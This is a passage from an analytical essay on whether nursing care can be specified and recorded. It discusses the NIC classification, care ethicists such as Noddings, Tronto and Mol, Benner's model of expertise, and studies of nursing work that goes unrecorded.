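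The designers relied on their own unwritten sense of what nursing is, as well as statistics, when they decided what to write down. Even an item with quite consistent survey ratings (a reliability coefficient of 0.73 in the observers' example) could end up as an outlier or in a leftover category if it did not match a recognisable piece of nursing. The observers do not treat this as cheating, because a coefficient can't be interpreted until somebody has an idea of what it is measuring.

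### What the team left vague on purpose

The Iowa team left the activities loose to respect local differences, but also for more defensive reasons. Accountants find it harder to give parts of a nurse's job to cheaper staff when they can't see the parts. The designers also expected ward nurses to resist a form that broke their work into steps too obvious to mention, and if they did, the hospital would get no record at all.

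The designers thought NIC would need fewer words over time. They argued that doctors' lists can be brief because every doctor knows the standard treatment for appendicitis, and that NIC could lose some of its detail once nursing education was equally standard. The shorter version would work only for readers who had that training.

Work that a code leaves vague can become what the observers call "doubly invisible". When hospitals threw away the nurses' notes, everyone knew that an empty record was not evidence of anything. Once a hospital adopts a list that people believe to be complete, a reader may take an empty line to mean that the nurse did nothing. Straightening the bedcovers or moving a patient's hand closer to the call button was always invisible to the accountants. Now it also looks as though someone checked the list for such work and did not find it. The work of assistants and technicians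 can become invisible in the same way, because nurses who define their own job precisely may come to depend on help that no list mentions.

The observers argue for this effect but did not measure how often managers misread a blank. A manager who had once worked as a nurse might read it correctly. Studies that compare the care patients receive with what nurses chart can show how much the two differ, but not how people interpret the difference.

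Records kept in NIC's own terms can't show whether the list leaves out anything vital, so the designers can't use them to show that nothing is missing. Bowker and colleagues add that it is hard for anyone to step outside the system and show what it has dropped. Nurses who have only just switched to the list are probably the best witnesses inside a hospital, because they still remember how they used to describe their work. At one of NIC's four test sites, nurses said that using it was like going to a foreign country where they had to speak the language, and to a new country every day. They felt that they had gone from being experts to novices.

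That complaint covered a new computer system as well as the list, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to NIC. The implementation team also suspected that nurses sometimes picked a term already on the screen instead of searching for the right one. If so, the records would contain plausible but inaccurate entries, which are harder to detect than missing ones.

### A ward in northern Norway

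Watching nurses at work provides evidence that the records lack. In *Standardisation of work*, Ellingsen, Monteiro and Munkvold (2007) noted that earlier research on NANDA-I and NIC included little about nurses' actual work. They studied a psychogeriatric ward at the University Hospital of Northern Norway that had recently begun using both lists in its electronic records. The ward had 15 rooms for patients aged 65 or over with conditions such as dementia and anxiety. Between May and December 2005, the researchers conducted 15 interviews, mostly with nurses, and spent 80 hours observing, mainly in the duty room while staff wrote and discussed reports. They also read the plans and reports and attended four project meetings.

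Nurses used the upper part of the software's screen to write a report in their own words, usually three times a day. The lower part held the care plan, made up of NANDA-I diagnoses and NIC interventions, under which nurses could type instructions. The nurses who ran the project hoped the plan would replace most of the report, so that staff would write only about departures from the plan. One of them wanted to leave out details such as whether a patient had eaten four slices of bread with jam or whether her husband had brought five roses. But nobody can safely decide in advance that such details are trivial, because they may be the most important news of the day if the patient has been refusing food or asking why her husband never comes.

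Staff on the ward generally considered the new system a success. A nurse who covered four wards at night could open a plan and immediately see what trouble to expect, and staff no longer had to read everything aloud in meetings. The department's other three wards were more reluctant. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that this was partly because their patients changed less often, so the staff already knew them and had less need for an overview. Codes seem to help most when a nurse doesn't already know the patient.

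The nurses made the codes work by adding to them. One said that many of the codes, by themselves, "say absolutely nothing". To the diagnosis "risk for violence against others", staff added that the patient made verbal threats and behaved threateningly when they imposed restrictions. In one plan, six of the eleven diagnoses had additions like this. When nobody knew whether a newly admitted woman was hallucinating, a nurse typed a question mark after the diagnosis. For a patient who would not eat, the plan included suggestions to try different foods and places, ask him each time what he wanted, and sit with him.

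Nurses also changed the order of interventions in care plans. One woman no longer noticed things on her left side after a stroke, and she was so anxious that she often shouted. Her nurse considered reducing the anxiety by far the most important intervention, but it was far down the plan, so she moved it to the top. NIC has no way of ranking interventions, so she could record her judgement only in the order of the lines. Perhaps no committee could have written a general rule for when anxiety comes before sleep or a wound in the mouth, but the nurse could easily say which came first for this patient, and why.

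Nurses entered some information twice. The same nurse could not decide whether the instructions to talk to the woman and keep her informed belonged under anxiety or under the loss of awareness on her left side. She put them under anxiety, then added "explain what is going on" under the other heading. Another patient's dietary restrictions were already in his plan, but a nurse repeated them in the report because she knew that colleagues read the report aloud at the change of shift, but not the plan. A database designer would probably remove the repetition, and the next shift might then miss the restrictions and give a diabetic patient cake.

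Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the standard would not have worked unless nurses had transformed it. That is plausible, but they had no comparison ward that used the codes unchanged. Some of the changes also compensated for poor software, which made searching slow and gave nurses no direct way to link a diagnosis to its interventions. The study is more persuasive about what the codes lacked, which was mostly detail about particular patients. Nurses wrote this detail in ordinary words as soon as they had a text box. The codes lacked it because a general list can't contain it, not because it was tacit.

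The new plan also disrupted the use of nurses' reports as an account of the patient shared with psychologists and physiotherapists. On one of the old paper reports, a nurse had noted that a patient exercised but soon got tired. The physiotherapist wrote underneath that the patient had followed instructions less well than the day before but had walked without apparent pain. The plan was for nurses only, and the more nurses relied on it, the less they would put in the reports that everyone read. A head nurse from another department raised the same concern about patients, who help to write their own documentation but don't speak in the terms of a classification. In May 2005 the hospital's head nurses decided not to go ahead with NANDA-I and NIC for the time being, though the psychogeriatric ward carried on.

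### The case for recording it anyway

NIC's designers answered the criticism with their original argument for the project, that nobody pays for or studies work that leaves no record. One nurse, objecting to nursing being included in the room charge, said, "I am not a bed!" The designers also wanted to replace anecdote with research. If hospitals coded diagnoses, interventions and outcomes, researchers could check which kinds of care helped which kinds of patients.

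McCloskey, one of those designers, accepted that managers might use the list to take work away from nurses. She thought it better for nurses to face the question than to leave it tacit, because the list "forces nurses to be responsible, accountable, health care providers". She said doctors had long been dealing with such questions.

Events on the Norwegian ward partly support her. The plan was meant for clinical care, but staff soon began to use it to work out how many people they needed. When a colleague was updating a plan, one of the project nurses said to include the patient's need for one-to-one attention, because they had to be precise about resources. A need that everyone on the ward knew about could then count in staffing decisions. Bowker and colleagues make a similar point with John King's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", and they add that this holds even when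 the people producing the numbers don't believe them. So the reply gives nurses a good reason to get their work into the record in some form, but it doesn't make the recorded form accurate.

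## Why do care ethicists doubt that good care can be listed?

Leech therapy, cart checks and culture brokerage were each added to NIC after somebody pressed for them. Care ethicists have an objection that no number of such additions would answer. Care ethics is the moral theory that starts from relationships and from responding to particular needs, not from general rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, people most often define care as a practice or a virtue. If they are right, a nurse could carry out every item on a very good list and still care for her patient badly.

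### Noddings on the particular person

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, made an early and strong version of the objection in *Caring* (1984). She calls the two people in a caring relation the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring puts her own plans aside and takes in what the cared-for is going through, which Noddings distinguishes from imagining how she would feel in his place. Her motives then shift towards his good. For example, when a baby cries, the mother feels that something is wrong and starts comforting the child before she works out what it is.

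A fixed rule can't determine what the one-caring does next, because she is attending to someone she never fully understands, in circumstances that keep changing. Noddings expects her actions to be predictable in outline but not in detail. As a rough test, Noddings has outsiders ask whether the action helped, or was reasonably likely to, and whether the one-caring varies what she does. Noddings suspects that someone who always responds by rule mainly wants credit for caring.

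Noddings also describes how care goes wrong in institutions. Somebody thinks "I must do something", a group discusses the case, and the thought becomes "Something must be done". The group writes requirements, which staff may come to satisfy without being present to the patient. Noddings accepts objective thinking, since an ill-informed carer can do harm, but she warns against switching to it too early and failing to switch back. NIC has an entry called Presence, for being with another person in times of need, but a nurse could chart it even if she hadn't been paying attention to the patient.

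In her later essay *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings adds that no caring relation exists unless the cared-for acknowledges the effort, if only with a sigh of relief. This seems too strong for nursing. The sedated woman in the operating theatre could acknowledge nothing, yet the nurse's hand on her shoulder looks like care, and Noddings would give the nurse credit for trying. The essay more usefully distinguishes assumed needs, which an institution settles before it meets anyone, from expressed needs. When teachers listen to their students, she writes, they discover new needs, drop some of the assumed ones and modify many others.

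### Tronto's four elements

Joan Tronto, a political scientist, and Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases. Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) attaches a moral quality to each. The last column applies her scheme to the frightened man with the drip.

| Phase | Moral quality | On the ward at night |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | The nurse sees that he is afraid as well as restless |
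| Taking care of: accepting responsibility for the need | Responsibility | She treats his fear as her job |
| Care-giving: doing the work | Competence | She checks the drip correctly and knows how to calm him |
| Care-receiving: the person's response | Responsiveness | She notices whether he relaxes or pulls away |

Tronto cares more about results than Noddings does. She imagines a school that orders a man who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, and the administrators can say they have taken care of the problem, but the children still learn no mathematics. Tronto concludes that competence is part of the morality of care, and that good intentions do not excuse incompetence. Someone therefore has to check whether the work succeeded.

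However, she denies that the four words could serve as instructions. Care involves conflict, and a nurse told to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive still has to judge which of two patients to go to first, based on what she knows about them and about who else could help.

Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, argues for more explicitness than one might expect from a care ethicist. A high school teacher told Tronto that she could tell how good a school was within ten minutes of entering it, because "you can just tell" which buildings have caring staff. Tronto believes her, but replies that citizens without this tacit knowledge also need to judge institutions. She disagrees with Noddings's proposal to model care institutions on the family. A family can leave its purposes, lines of authority and members' peculiarities unspoken because its members have grown up together,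 whereas strangers in an institution have to work these out deliberately.

Tronto mostly wants institutions to spell out their purposes, who holds power and who decides what people need, but she is wary of spelling out the care itself. She argues that an institution that treats needs as fixed will probably do harm, and that nobody wants to receive care according to a standard model. For example, she describes a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to enter assisted living because the homes near her ban pets and she would lose her dog. Tronto's remedy is a regular place to argue about needs. She thinks home care workers, who spend their days alone in other people's houses, should meet in paid time to compare notes.

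She also reports a puzzle from Fisher's research, in which caring often seemed to consist of something "extra". Once an institution promises the extra, it becomes routine. If a hospital listed a hand on the arm as a standard act for anxious patients, the gesture might no longer comfort them much.

### Mr Zomer's notebook

Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher and ethnographer, based *The Logic of Care* (2008) on consultations she observed at a diabetes clinic in a university hospital and on interviews with patients and staff. In one of her cases, a doctor tells a Mr Zomer that tight control of his blood sugar would lower his risk of later damage to his eyes, arteries and nerves. Mr Zomer agrees to measure it five times a day on one working day a week, but at the next visit his notebook is almost empty.

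In Mol's account of good care, Mr Zomer, who works in road construction, has not done the blood sugar measurements he agreed to. If care were a matter of respecting choices, the doctor might conclude that he had changed his mind. A nurse instead asks what made measuring difficult. He doesn't want to prick his finger in front of his colleagues, and the only private place is a dirty mobile toilet some distance away. If he kept going there, they would accuse him of dodging work. The nurse suggests one measurement a day on five days instead. If that fails too, they will try something else.

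For Mol, good care is this continued adjustment of treatment, equipment, habits and hopes to one another. The aims change too. When laboratories measured blood sugar about every three months, everyone was pleased with a fasting level below 10 millimoles per litre. Once patients had portable monitors, the target in many cases became staying below 10 all day, and more patients then had episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Mol concludes that setting the target is part of the treatment, and that nobody has the criteria for good care in advance.

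Mol's own book contains evidence that good care can be listed. A physician at the clinic gave all the patients a short questionnaire about recent episodes of low blood sugar, and they reported many more than the doctors had expected, apparently because the doctors had not routinely asked. Mol takes this as a reason to pay closer attention to each patient, but it is at least as good a reason to put the question on a list. She also limits her claims to diabetes care in the Netherlands, where no cure was available and patients had to trade one good against another every day. Nurses changing a dressing probably face fewer such trade-offs.

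Mol and her co-editors call this kind of adjustment tinkering. *Tinkering as Collective Practice* (2021) extends the idea to groups, because relatives, other professionals and community organisations may bring conflicting values, and a nurse and patient cannot settle those conflicts alone. In *Care in Practice*, Mol, Moser and Pols (2010) warn that rules designed for other activities may erode care, and they note that much of care is not verbal. They still want people to write about care, because they hope that finding the right words will make it easier to defend. Mol recommends case reports and patients' stories.

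### Experts who stop following rules

Patricia Benner, an American nurse, reached a similar view by studying skill. In *From Novice to Expert* (1984), she applied a model of learning that the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had developed from chess players and pilots. It has five stages:

1. The novice has no experience of the situation and follows rules that take no account of context.
2. The advanced beginner recognises features that keep recurring but can't rank them by importance.
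3. The competent nurse plans deliberately and has clear priorities.
4. The proficient nurse sees the situation as a whole and notices when the expected picture fails to appear.
5. The expert grasps the situation intuitively and goes straight to the problem.

According to the nursing site Daily Nurse, a nurse at the last stage no longer needs an analytic principle to get from her understanding to the right action. Benner thought that rules could even hinder skilled nurses. She wrote that proficient nurses tend to become frustrated when given a rule without context, and think of cases that contradict it. But she also said that experts need highly skilled analysis in situations they have never met before, as quoted in UAMS Health's *Benners Stages of Clinical Competence* (2023). She made a list of her own, too. Her book sorts nurses' stories into 31 competencies, which it explains mostly through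 the stories.

The model offers one explanation for why nurses at a NIC test site felt they had gone from experts to novices. They had to look up terms for things they had long done without naming. But the feeling may not have lasted, since people who learn a new language usually stop translating eventually.

Ina Wagner, an Austrian researcher on technology and work, brought care ethics into the design of computer systems. Her 1993 paper *Women's Voice*, on nursing information systems, is the research on French and Austrian hospitals that the observers of the Iowa team cited. Its title recalls *In a Different Voice* (1982), by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, one of the founding books of care ethics. Wagner treated the design of these systems as both political and technical, because nurses, doctors and managers want different things from the same record. Their differing needs are another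 reason to doubt that good care can be listed. Even if nurses could agree on a faithful description of their care, a manager might need a different one, and the software may have room for only one.

### An open letter to Iowa

The Iowa team was more optimistic about what writing could do. *Construction and validation of a taxonomy of nursing interventions* (1995) predicted that standard classifications would make explicit what was still "largely implicit" about nursing practice. In the same year, the nursing scholar William Cody attacked NIC in an open letter to *Nursing Outlook*, which Bowker and colleagues quote. Cody asked why the team had not seriously discussed nursing theory, and how it could standardise the profession's language by adopting the language of "only one paradigm". He thought the team was deliberately excluding the theorists who had first given nursing academic standing.

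The team replied that building a classification was a radical shift in how nurses construct theory, and that the grand models "are not debated, but transcended". They wrote that nursing had reached the point of abandoning those models as the basis of its science.

This answer misses part of the complaint. The team built NIC from descriptions of practice, which looks neutral between theories, but NIC is a list of treatments, so every entry presents nursing as something one person does to another for a result. A theorist who thinks that the nurse's main task is to be with patients while they make sense of their illness would have to describe being with them as a technique to fit it into the list. Cody's letter is therefore not really about tacit knowledge, since even an explicit theory can lose out when every hospital has to fill in a form based on a different one.

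### The argument in four steps

Noddings, Tronto, Mol and Benner disagree about a good deal, but they share roughly this line of reasoning:

1. Good care answers the need that this patient has now.
2. Part of that need comes to light only when the nurse meets the patient.
3. A list fixes the nurse's acts before they meet.
4. So a nurse can do everything on the list and still not give good care.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but patients share many needs. Anyone who can't move needs somebody to turn them before they get pressure sores, and anyone about to receive a drug needs the nurse to check that it is the right one. A list can contain nearly everything that matters for such needs. The argument doesn't show how much of nursing a list would miss, and that amount must differ between an operating theatre and a hospice.

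"Comes to light" in the second premise could mean that people discover an existing need or that they work out what the need is. Mr Zomer's difficulty existed before anyone asked about it. The toilet was dirty and far away, and a longer questionnaire might have revealed this. Another of Mol's patients, Dirk Gevaert, was 32, ran a small company and drove to visit his clients. Keeping his blood sugar high protected him from a sudden drop at the wheel but endangered his eyesight, while lowering it might mean losing his work. If he had not yet decided which mattered more to him, no questionnaire could have revealed the answer. Only cases like his support the claim that some needs cannot go on a list, because the answer doesn't exist until people work it out.

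The third premise is false of some lists. NIC's entry on spiritual support includes providing the articles that the patient prefers, so the nurse has to work out at the bedside what those are. A list could even include the item "Find out what this patient needs, and provide it". A nurse who did everything on that list would be giving good care, so the conclusion would no longer follow. Care ethicists can fairly reply that such an item only restates the aim. It is nearly useless to anyone who doesn't already know how to carry it out, and nobody could tell from a chart whether a nurse had done it.

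### Checkable or faithful

This reply points to a dilemma for anyone who writes a list. "Be open to the patient's feelings", which is close to one of the activities in NIC's entry on spiritual support, captures what the nurse should aim for, but a tick beside it is very weak evidence that she did it. "Sit with the patient for ten minutes" is easy to check with a clock, but a nurse can spend those ten minutes planning her weekend, and a patient who wants to sleep would rather she left.

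Careful drafting helps somewhat. Following the instruction "Ask the patient what worries him most and write down his answer in his own words" leaves evidence in the chart, and a nurse can hardly do it without listening at all. It can still fail if the patient doesn't want to say, or if the nurse asks in a tone that discourages an answer. The dilemma is much milder for some items, such as "Check the patient's name before giving the drug," which is easy to observe and close to what the hospital wants.

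Most of the dilemma is about auditing good care, not specifying it. Specifying care means telling a nurse what to do, while auditing it means checking afterwards whether she did it, usually from a record and often without having been in the room. An experienced nurse who reads "Be open to the patient's feelings" before she sees a patient can act on it, and the difficulty starts when somebody else wants proof that she did.

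Even the audit problem is partly a matter of how much work checking takes. Tronto's schoolteacher thought she could recognise a caring school in ten minutes. If several experienced nurses watched a colleague and independently agreed on whether she had been open to her patient, the item would be checkable, though this would take a lot of work and could not be done from the chart. An auditor could also apply Noddings's test of variation to records by looking at many patients together. If thirty anxious people had all received the same ten minutes, something would probably be wrong. INKA's complaint about identical care plans is much the same.

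Mol argues that current forms of accountability leave no room for doubt because they require professionals to prove that they do well. She proposes instead that staff, patients and critical outsiders examine what tends to go wrong, in a setting where nobody has to be defensive. This might well improve a ward, but an insurer could hardly use it to set payments, because staff would stop being candid once money depended on what they admitted.

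Noddings is willing to give up some checking. She suggests that because people cannot measure receptivity, they may have to sustain some things in life and education by faith. That seems risky for patients who depend on strangers. Mol describes a Mr Gradus, whose insulin pump stopped working soon after he moved house. His new doctor didn't know the model, his old hospital passed him from one person to another, and the manufacturer finally told him that it no longer supplied spare parts. He had no syringe and didn't know whether it was safe to eat. A written rule about who must help when a pump fails would have helped him more than a sensitive nurse he never reached.

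Some of the difficulty does concern specification. A new nurse needs stories, examples and correction from colleagues before she can follow an instruction like "Be open to the patient's feelings". Teachers can supply these, so this part of care can be taught even though a list can't fully convey it. Conflicts like Mr Gevaert's are harder. A list can usefully include both considerations and state that the patient decides, but it can't contain the decision. On this evidence, the care ethicists are right that some of good care resists specification, but that part looks smaller than their language suggests.

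### The case against praising intuition

Critics of Benner reject the idea that an expert's unspoken judgement deserves special trust. *Benner and expertise in nursing* (1995) argues that her account is a retreat into tradition and authority. If a senior nurse on a ward doesn't have to give reasons for her judgement, a junior who disagrees has no reasoning to challenge.

The philosopher John Paley and his colleagues made the criticism more specific in a 2007 paper, which compared nursing theorists' "ways of knowing" with psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Intuition belongs with the fast kind, which experiments have shown to be prone to systematic errors. For example, people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they remember an example of it. A nurse whose quiet patient collapsed last week may feel certain that tonight's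 quiet patient is about to collapse too. Her certainty is weak evidence that she is right, so Paley wants her to check it with slower reasoning. Benner does ask for analysis in unfamiliar situations, but she trusts experts most in situations that feel familiar, where this error can still occur. Nurses' intuitions would have to be tested to find out how accurate they are.

In 2008, the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy drew on chess research to propose a replacement for Benner's theory. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master can rebuild most of it from memory. When the pieces are placed at random, the master loses most of this advantage over weaker players. Masters therefore rely on a very large store of familiar patterns, many of them linked to suitable moves, rather than on a better memory in general.

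On this theory, a nurse who has looked after hundreds of patients has stored combinations of skin colour, breathing and behaviour, together with what usually happened next and what helped. She recognises a pattern instantly but can't say how. Gobet and Chassy also think Benner separates intuition from analysis too sharply, since they believe experts recognise a pattern and then reason about it. If they are right, the nurse's knowledge can be explained even though she can't put it into words, much like Collins's somatic tacit knowledge. Their theory also explains why a short list is inadequate, since an expert knows more patterns than anyone could read through in a handbook.

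These replies weaken Benner's position more than Noddings's, Tronto's or Mol's. Mr Gevaert's nurse might use pattern recognition to predict that a lower target will probably cause him trouble on the road, but she can't use it to determine whether he should value his eyesight above his company.

A third criticism, which applies to all of them, comes from *The Complexities of Care* (2006), edited by Sioban Nelson, a historian of nursing, and Suzanne Gordon, a journalist (not the Marjory Gordon who worked on nursing diagnoses). They object to the "virtue script", their term for the way nurses and their organisations describe nursing as kindness, compassion and being there for people. The script has religious roots, and it once helped respectable women to do intimate work with strangers' bodies. Nelson and Gordon argue that it now hides what nurses know. While a nurse washes a patient, she may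 be checking his skin for sores, his breathing for signs of infection and his answers for confusion. A manager who sees only kindness has no reason to pay for her education, or to worry about replacing her with someone cheaper.

The care ethicists agree that society undervalues this work. Tronto observes that care is the worst paid and least respected kind of work, except for doctors, and Noddings thinks this is probably because people have long regarded it as women's work. If Noddings is right, a better description may not raise nurses' pay by much. Surgeons also rely on skills they can't fully put into words, and hospitals don't pay them less for it. But Nelson and Gordon have a good point about who suffers when care goes undescribed. The note about one-to-one attention in the Norwegian ward's plan only crudely described what that patient received, but it gave the ward something to ask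 for.

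## What do nurses do that never reaches the record?

According to a familiar saying in nursing, care that nobody recorded was never given. De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues (2010), in *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!*, checked the saying against practice in an Italian hospital. They observed the nursing that 21 consecutive patients having major abdominal surgery received on day shifts during the first six days after admission. They interviewed the nurses briefly to check that they had understood what they saw, then looked in the patients' records to see which activities the nurses had written down.

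The nurses had recorded 40% of the activities that observers saw (37% of the assessments and 45% of the interventions). They had recorded 47% of the technical interventions but only 3% of the educational ones, in which a nurse teaches the patient something. Observers also saw nurses assess what patients needed to learn, but found none of these assessments in the records. Nurses recorded a smaller share of their activities on days when they did more.

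An inability to put care into words doesn't explain this pattern well. Teaching should be among the easiest care to record, because a nurse who explains to a patient how to look after his wound has already put it into words. Pain is also easy to write down, as a number from 0 to 10, yet nurses recorded assessments of pain less consistently than those of physical signs and risk factors. More than half of the technical work was also missing, although tasks such as changing a dressing are easy to describe.

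The method limits what the comparison can reveal about tacit care. In structured observation, researchers count an activity only if they already have a category for it, so all of the missing 60% was care that someone had already described. Anything a nurse did that fitted no category is left out of the 60%, and we can't tell from the figures how much of it there was.

The 40% figure also doesn't hold across all nursing. *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit* cites a comparison in which records matched 77.6% of the hygiene care that patients received, as well as research showing that nurses rarely document touch. Some of the Italian researchers later studied hospital discharge. In *Discharge of older patients with chronic diseases*, Ianni, Piredda and colleagues (2019) observed 1,224 nursing activities during 102 discharges, an average of 12 per patient. The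 number did not depend on the patient's age, gender or education, but it correlated with the nurse's work experience. They recommend plans and checklists, partly to improve recording. This makes sense as a remedy only if most of the unrecorded work can be listed.

### Notes in the pocket

Nurses keep some of what they leave out of the record in personal notes, which they carry in their pockets and commonly call scraps. They write these on whatever paper is to hand or in small notebooks. Researchers studied scraps on five acute wards for elderly patients at a district general hospital in the south of England. They observed 23 end-of-shift handovers and 146 hours of informal contact between nurses, interviewed 34 registered nurses, students and auxiliaries, and analysed the written records. They concluded that scraps contain a unique combination of personal and professional knowledge, and that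 nurses use them when deciding how to care for patients.

*Nurses' Scraps*, which describes a later project to collect such notes at a hospital in Southern California, attributes the English nurses' habit to shortcomings they saw in the official systems. A nurse can consult a paper scrap anywhere and lay it out to suit herself. If she moves to a ward where the layout no longer helps, she can change it or abandon it, whereas a hospital can't redesign its software for every nurse who changes wards.

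Knowledge missing from the official record is not always tacit, because nurses have already written some of it on scraps. But a scrap only has to make sense to its owner. "Bed 6, ring daughter first" might be all one nurse needs, while a colleague would have to ask why the daughter comes first and before what. Moving scraps into the record would require nurses to write more than they do now. It would also give more people access to the notes, and the English researchers were already worried about how nurses stored and threw away notes that could be confidential.

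### Keeping the patient moving

Nurses also spend a great deal of time keeping each patient's care moving between people and departments. In *Translational Mobilisation Theory*, Davina Allen (2018) calls this "organising work" and describes it based on her observations of nurses at a specialist hospital in Wales.

Suppose a woman is due to go home from hospital on Friday. She needs tablets from the pharmacy, a last visit from the physiotherapist, transport, and somebody to let her in at home. The people who provide these things each know part of her case and seldom meet. Allen found that staff turned to the nurses to find out what to do and when. Nurses made sure that things happened in the right order, that equipment was available and that one person's work fitted with another's. They also matched patients with beds, which in a hospital include staff, expertise and equipment. Allen's book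 *The Invisible Work of Nurses* has a chapter on this "match-making".

To do all this, a nurse keeps a running account of how the patient's care is progressing, which Allen calls a trajectory narrative. She updates it from conversations and the medical record, and tells it differently to different people. For operating theatre staff, who need to know whether a patient has dental crowns and when he last ate, she leaves out his favourite foods and his circle of friends.

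Allen cites an estimate that organising accounts for more than 70% of nurses' work. The figure can only be rough, since nurses do much of this work unplanned and in the middle of other tasks. But even a third would be a lot to overlook when hospitals work out how many nurses they need. Allen says that the usual workload models are based mainly on how ill the patients are, and include organisational work only under "professional judgement".

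She attributes the neglect largely to history rather than to tacit knowledge. Florence Nightingale counted administrative arrangements as part of nursing in 1860, but nurses later built their professional identity on a close emotional relationship with the patient, while general managers took over much of the running of hospitals. Lists of nursing work also leave out tasks that are easy to describe, such as ringing the pharmacy for the third time, which counts against the idea that they mainly miss tenderness.

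### Twenty years without a definition

"Providing presence" looks like a much better candidate for care that nobody can specify. SNOMED CT has had a code for it since 2003, filed under support, and the code joined the ICNP set in 2024. It still had no definition when Cathy Richardson, in the forum post *Creation of a definition for 386397008*, asked SNOMED International's nursing advisory group to help write one. The term was on the group's agenda for 15 April 2026, but the notes of that meeting, SNOMED International's *2026-04-15 Nursing Clinical Reference Group April Business Meeting* (2026), list no decision. The forum's index, SNOMED International's *Clinical Reference Groups Nursing CRG*, shows two replies to the post and no activity after 12 May 2026, but gives no outcome.

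In four focus groups, 27 nurses described presence as an intervention with several dimensions. They said it requires therapeutic communication and the nurse's own well-being, and that the nurse intends it to improve the patient's outcome. Their description covers what presence depends on and what it is for, but it would hardly help anyone decide whether a particular nurse had provided it on a given night.

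Researchers disagree about what presence is. In *A Critical Hermeneutic Analysis of Presence in Nursing Practice*, Bright (2015) reviewed the rival accounts and held long conversations with 11 experienced nurses. Some researchers treat presence as a technique that a nurse might apply in measured amounts, but most see it as a quality of the relationship. One scheme has four levels of presence: physical, partial, full and "transcendent". Its opponents reply that presence is all or nothing, and that the people involved know when it happens but nobody can measure it. A committee can't settle this by drafting more carefully, because a score of 2 out of 4 makes no sense to someone who thinks there are no levels.

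Bright also tells of Anita, a woman in her 80s who spent three months in hospital after a heart attack, much of it on a breathing tube and unable to respond. Afterwards she could describe the difference between the staff who had respected her and those who had treated her like "a piece of meat". This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that patients can sometimes report on presence even if they showed no reaction at the time. It also makes it more plausible that the theatre nurse's hand on the sedated woman's shoulder did her some good.

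Even so, the missing definition is weaker evidence than it looks that presence is beyond words. NIC defines its own entry for Presence, and the SNOMED group also struggles with much plainer terms. In October 2025 it discussed "attention to stoma" (a stoma is a surgical opening, often in the abdomen, that drains into a bag). Participants explained that nurses use the phrase for looking at the stoma without doing anything to it, and the group agreed that the wording was ambiguous (SNOMED International, *2025-10-20 Nursing Hybrid Business Meeting*, 2025). That ambiguity doesn't mean that looking at a stoma is beyond words. In February 2026, a member who works on NIC pointed out that its appendix defines "enhancement" and "promotion" but under each word tells the reader to see the other (SNOMED International, *2026-02-10 Nursing Clinical Reference Group*, 2026, chat log).

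Terms for relationships raise an extra difficulty. The agenda in SNOMED International's *2025-08-12 - Nursing CRG Meeting* (2025) includes a call for both a definition of "establishment of trust" and a case in which somebody would request it as a procedure. However well the term is defined, it would be odd to order trust for a particular day, as a doctor can order a blood test, because the patient has to supply most of the trust.

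### Five obstacles

The table below groups nursing care that is missing from the record by the reason it goes unrecorded. The categories are this report's own, and the same act can belong in more than one row.

| Obstacle | Example | What would get it into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has named it | Telling each colleague a different version of the patient's story, before Allen gave the story a name | A name, and somewhere to enter it |
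| It has a name but no agreed definition | Providing presence | A decision between rival accounts |
| It has a definition, but an onlooker can't observe it | Checking a stoma by eye | The nurse's own word that she checked |
| An onlooker can observe it, but it means little out of context | Not removing a drip line | The nurse's reason |
| Somebody left it out on purpose | A normal finding, where nurses chart only abnormal ones | A change of policy |

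The examples of the drip line and the normal finding come from *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper advising people who build AI systems from nurses' data. A nurse may leave a drip line in because the patient will need it for a procedure the next day, but on video this would look the same as forgetting to remove it. Some American health systems have nurses "chart by exception", or record only abnormal findings, so a blank can mean either that the nurse checked and all was well or that nobody checked.

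Most of these obstacles do not prevent anyone from specifying the care. An unnamed practice is usually easy to name once somebody has noticed it. One of Bright's nurses, Marlene, trained before nurses used the word "presence", and remembers her teachers telling her to be with patients as part of looking after them well. A hospital can start charting normal findings, just as the Iowa team added leeches to NIC once it felt secure enough. The stoma check is a problem only for an auditor, because "Look at the stoma every four hours" is a clear instruction.

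Undefined terms and acts that depend on context are harder. A few words about the drip line ("keep for tomorrow's scan") give a colleague all the context she needs. But when a nurse judges whether a frightened stranger would welcome a hand on his arm, there is no obvious limit to what might be relevant, and she may not know what decided it. Such a judgment could well be missing from the record because nobody can state it in full.

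### Other reasons for a blank

An empty line is still poor evidence of this, because nurses have many ordinary reasons to leave one, most obviously a lack of time. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care*, a 2018 analysis, counted manual entries in flowsheets, the grids in which nurses chart observations and care. It reports averages of 633 to 689 entries per 12-hour shift in intensive care and 631 to 875 in acute care, or about one a minute, breaks included. If those nurses were recording only 40% of what they did, like the ones in Italy, a full record would require an entry about every 25 seconds. This estimate is rough because it combines two countries and two ways of counting, but it suggests that a complete record would be impossible even if every act were easy to describe.

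Emergencies make the gaps in the record larger. Rossetti and colleagues describe a nurse who finishes a task for one patient a minute before another patient's heart stops. She may spend the next hour or more in the second patient's room, and nothing in the first patient's chart will explain the gap. If a manager mistakes it for idleness, her work becomes "doubly invisible", as the observers of the Iowa team put it. Some gaps mean the patient went without care, but it's impossible to tell which ones from the chart alone.

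The design of forms also causes gaps and false entries in the record. Flowsheets can hide a field until the nurse has filled in another, so she may never have seen the field she left empty, and may have typed the information somewhere else. False entries result from what Rossetti and colleagues call "hard stops", where the software won't let a nurse continue until she enters a value, even if the question has nothing to do with her patient.

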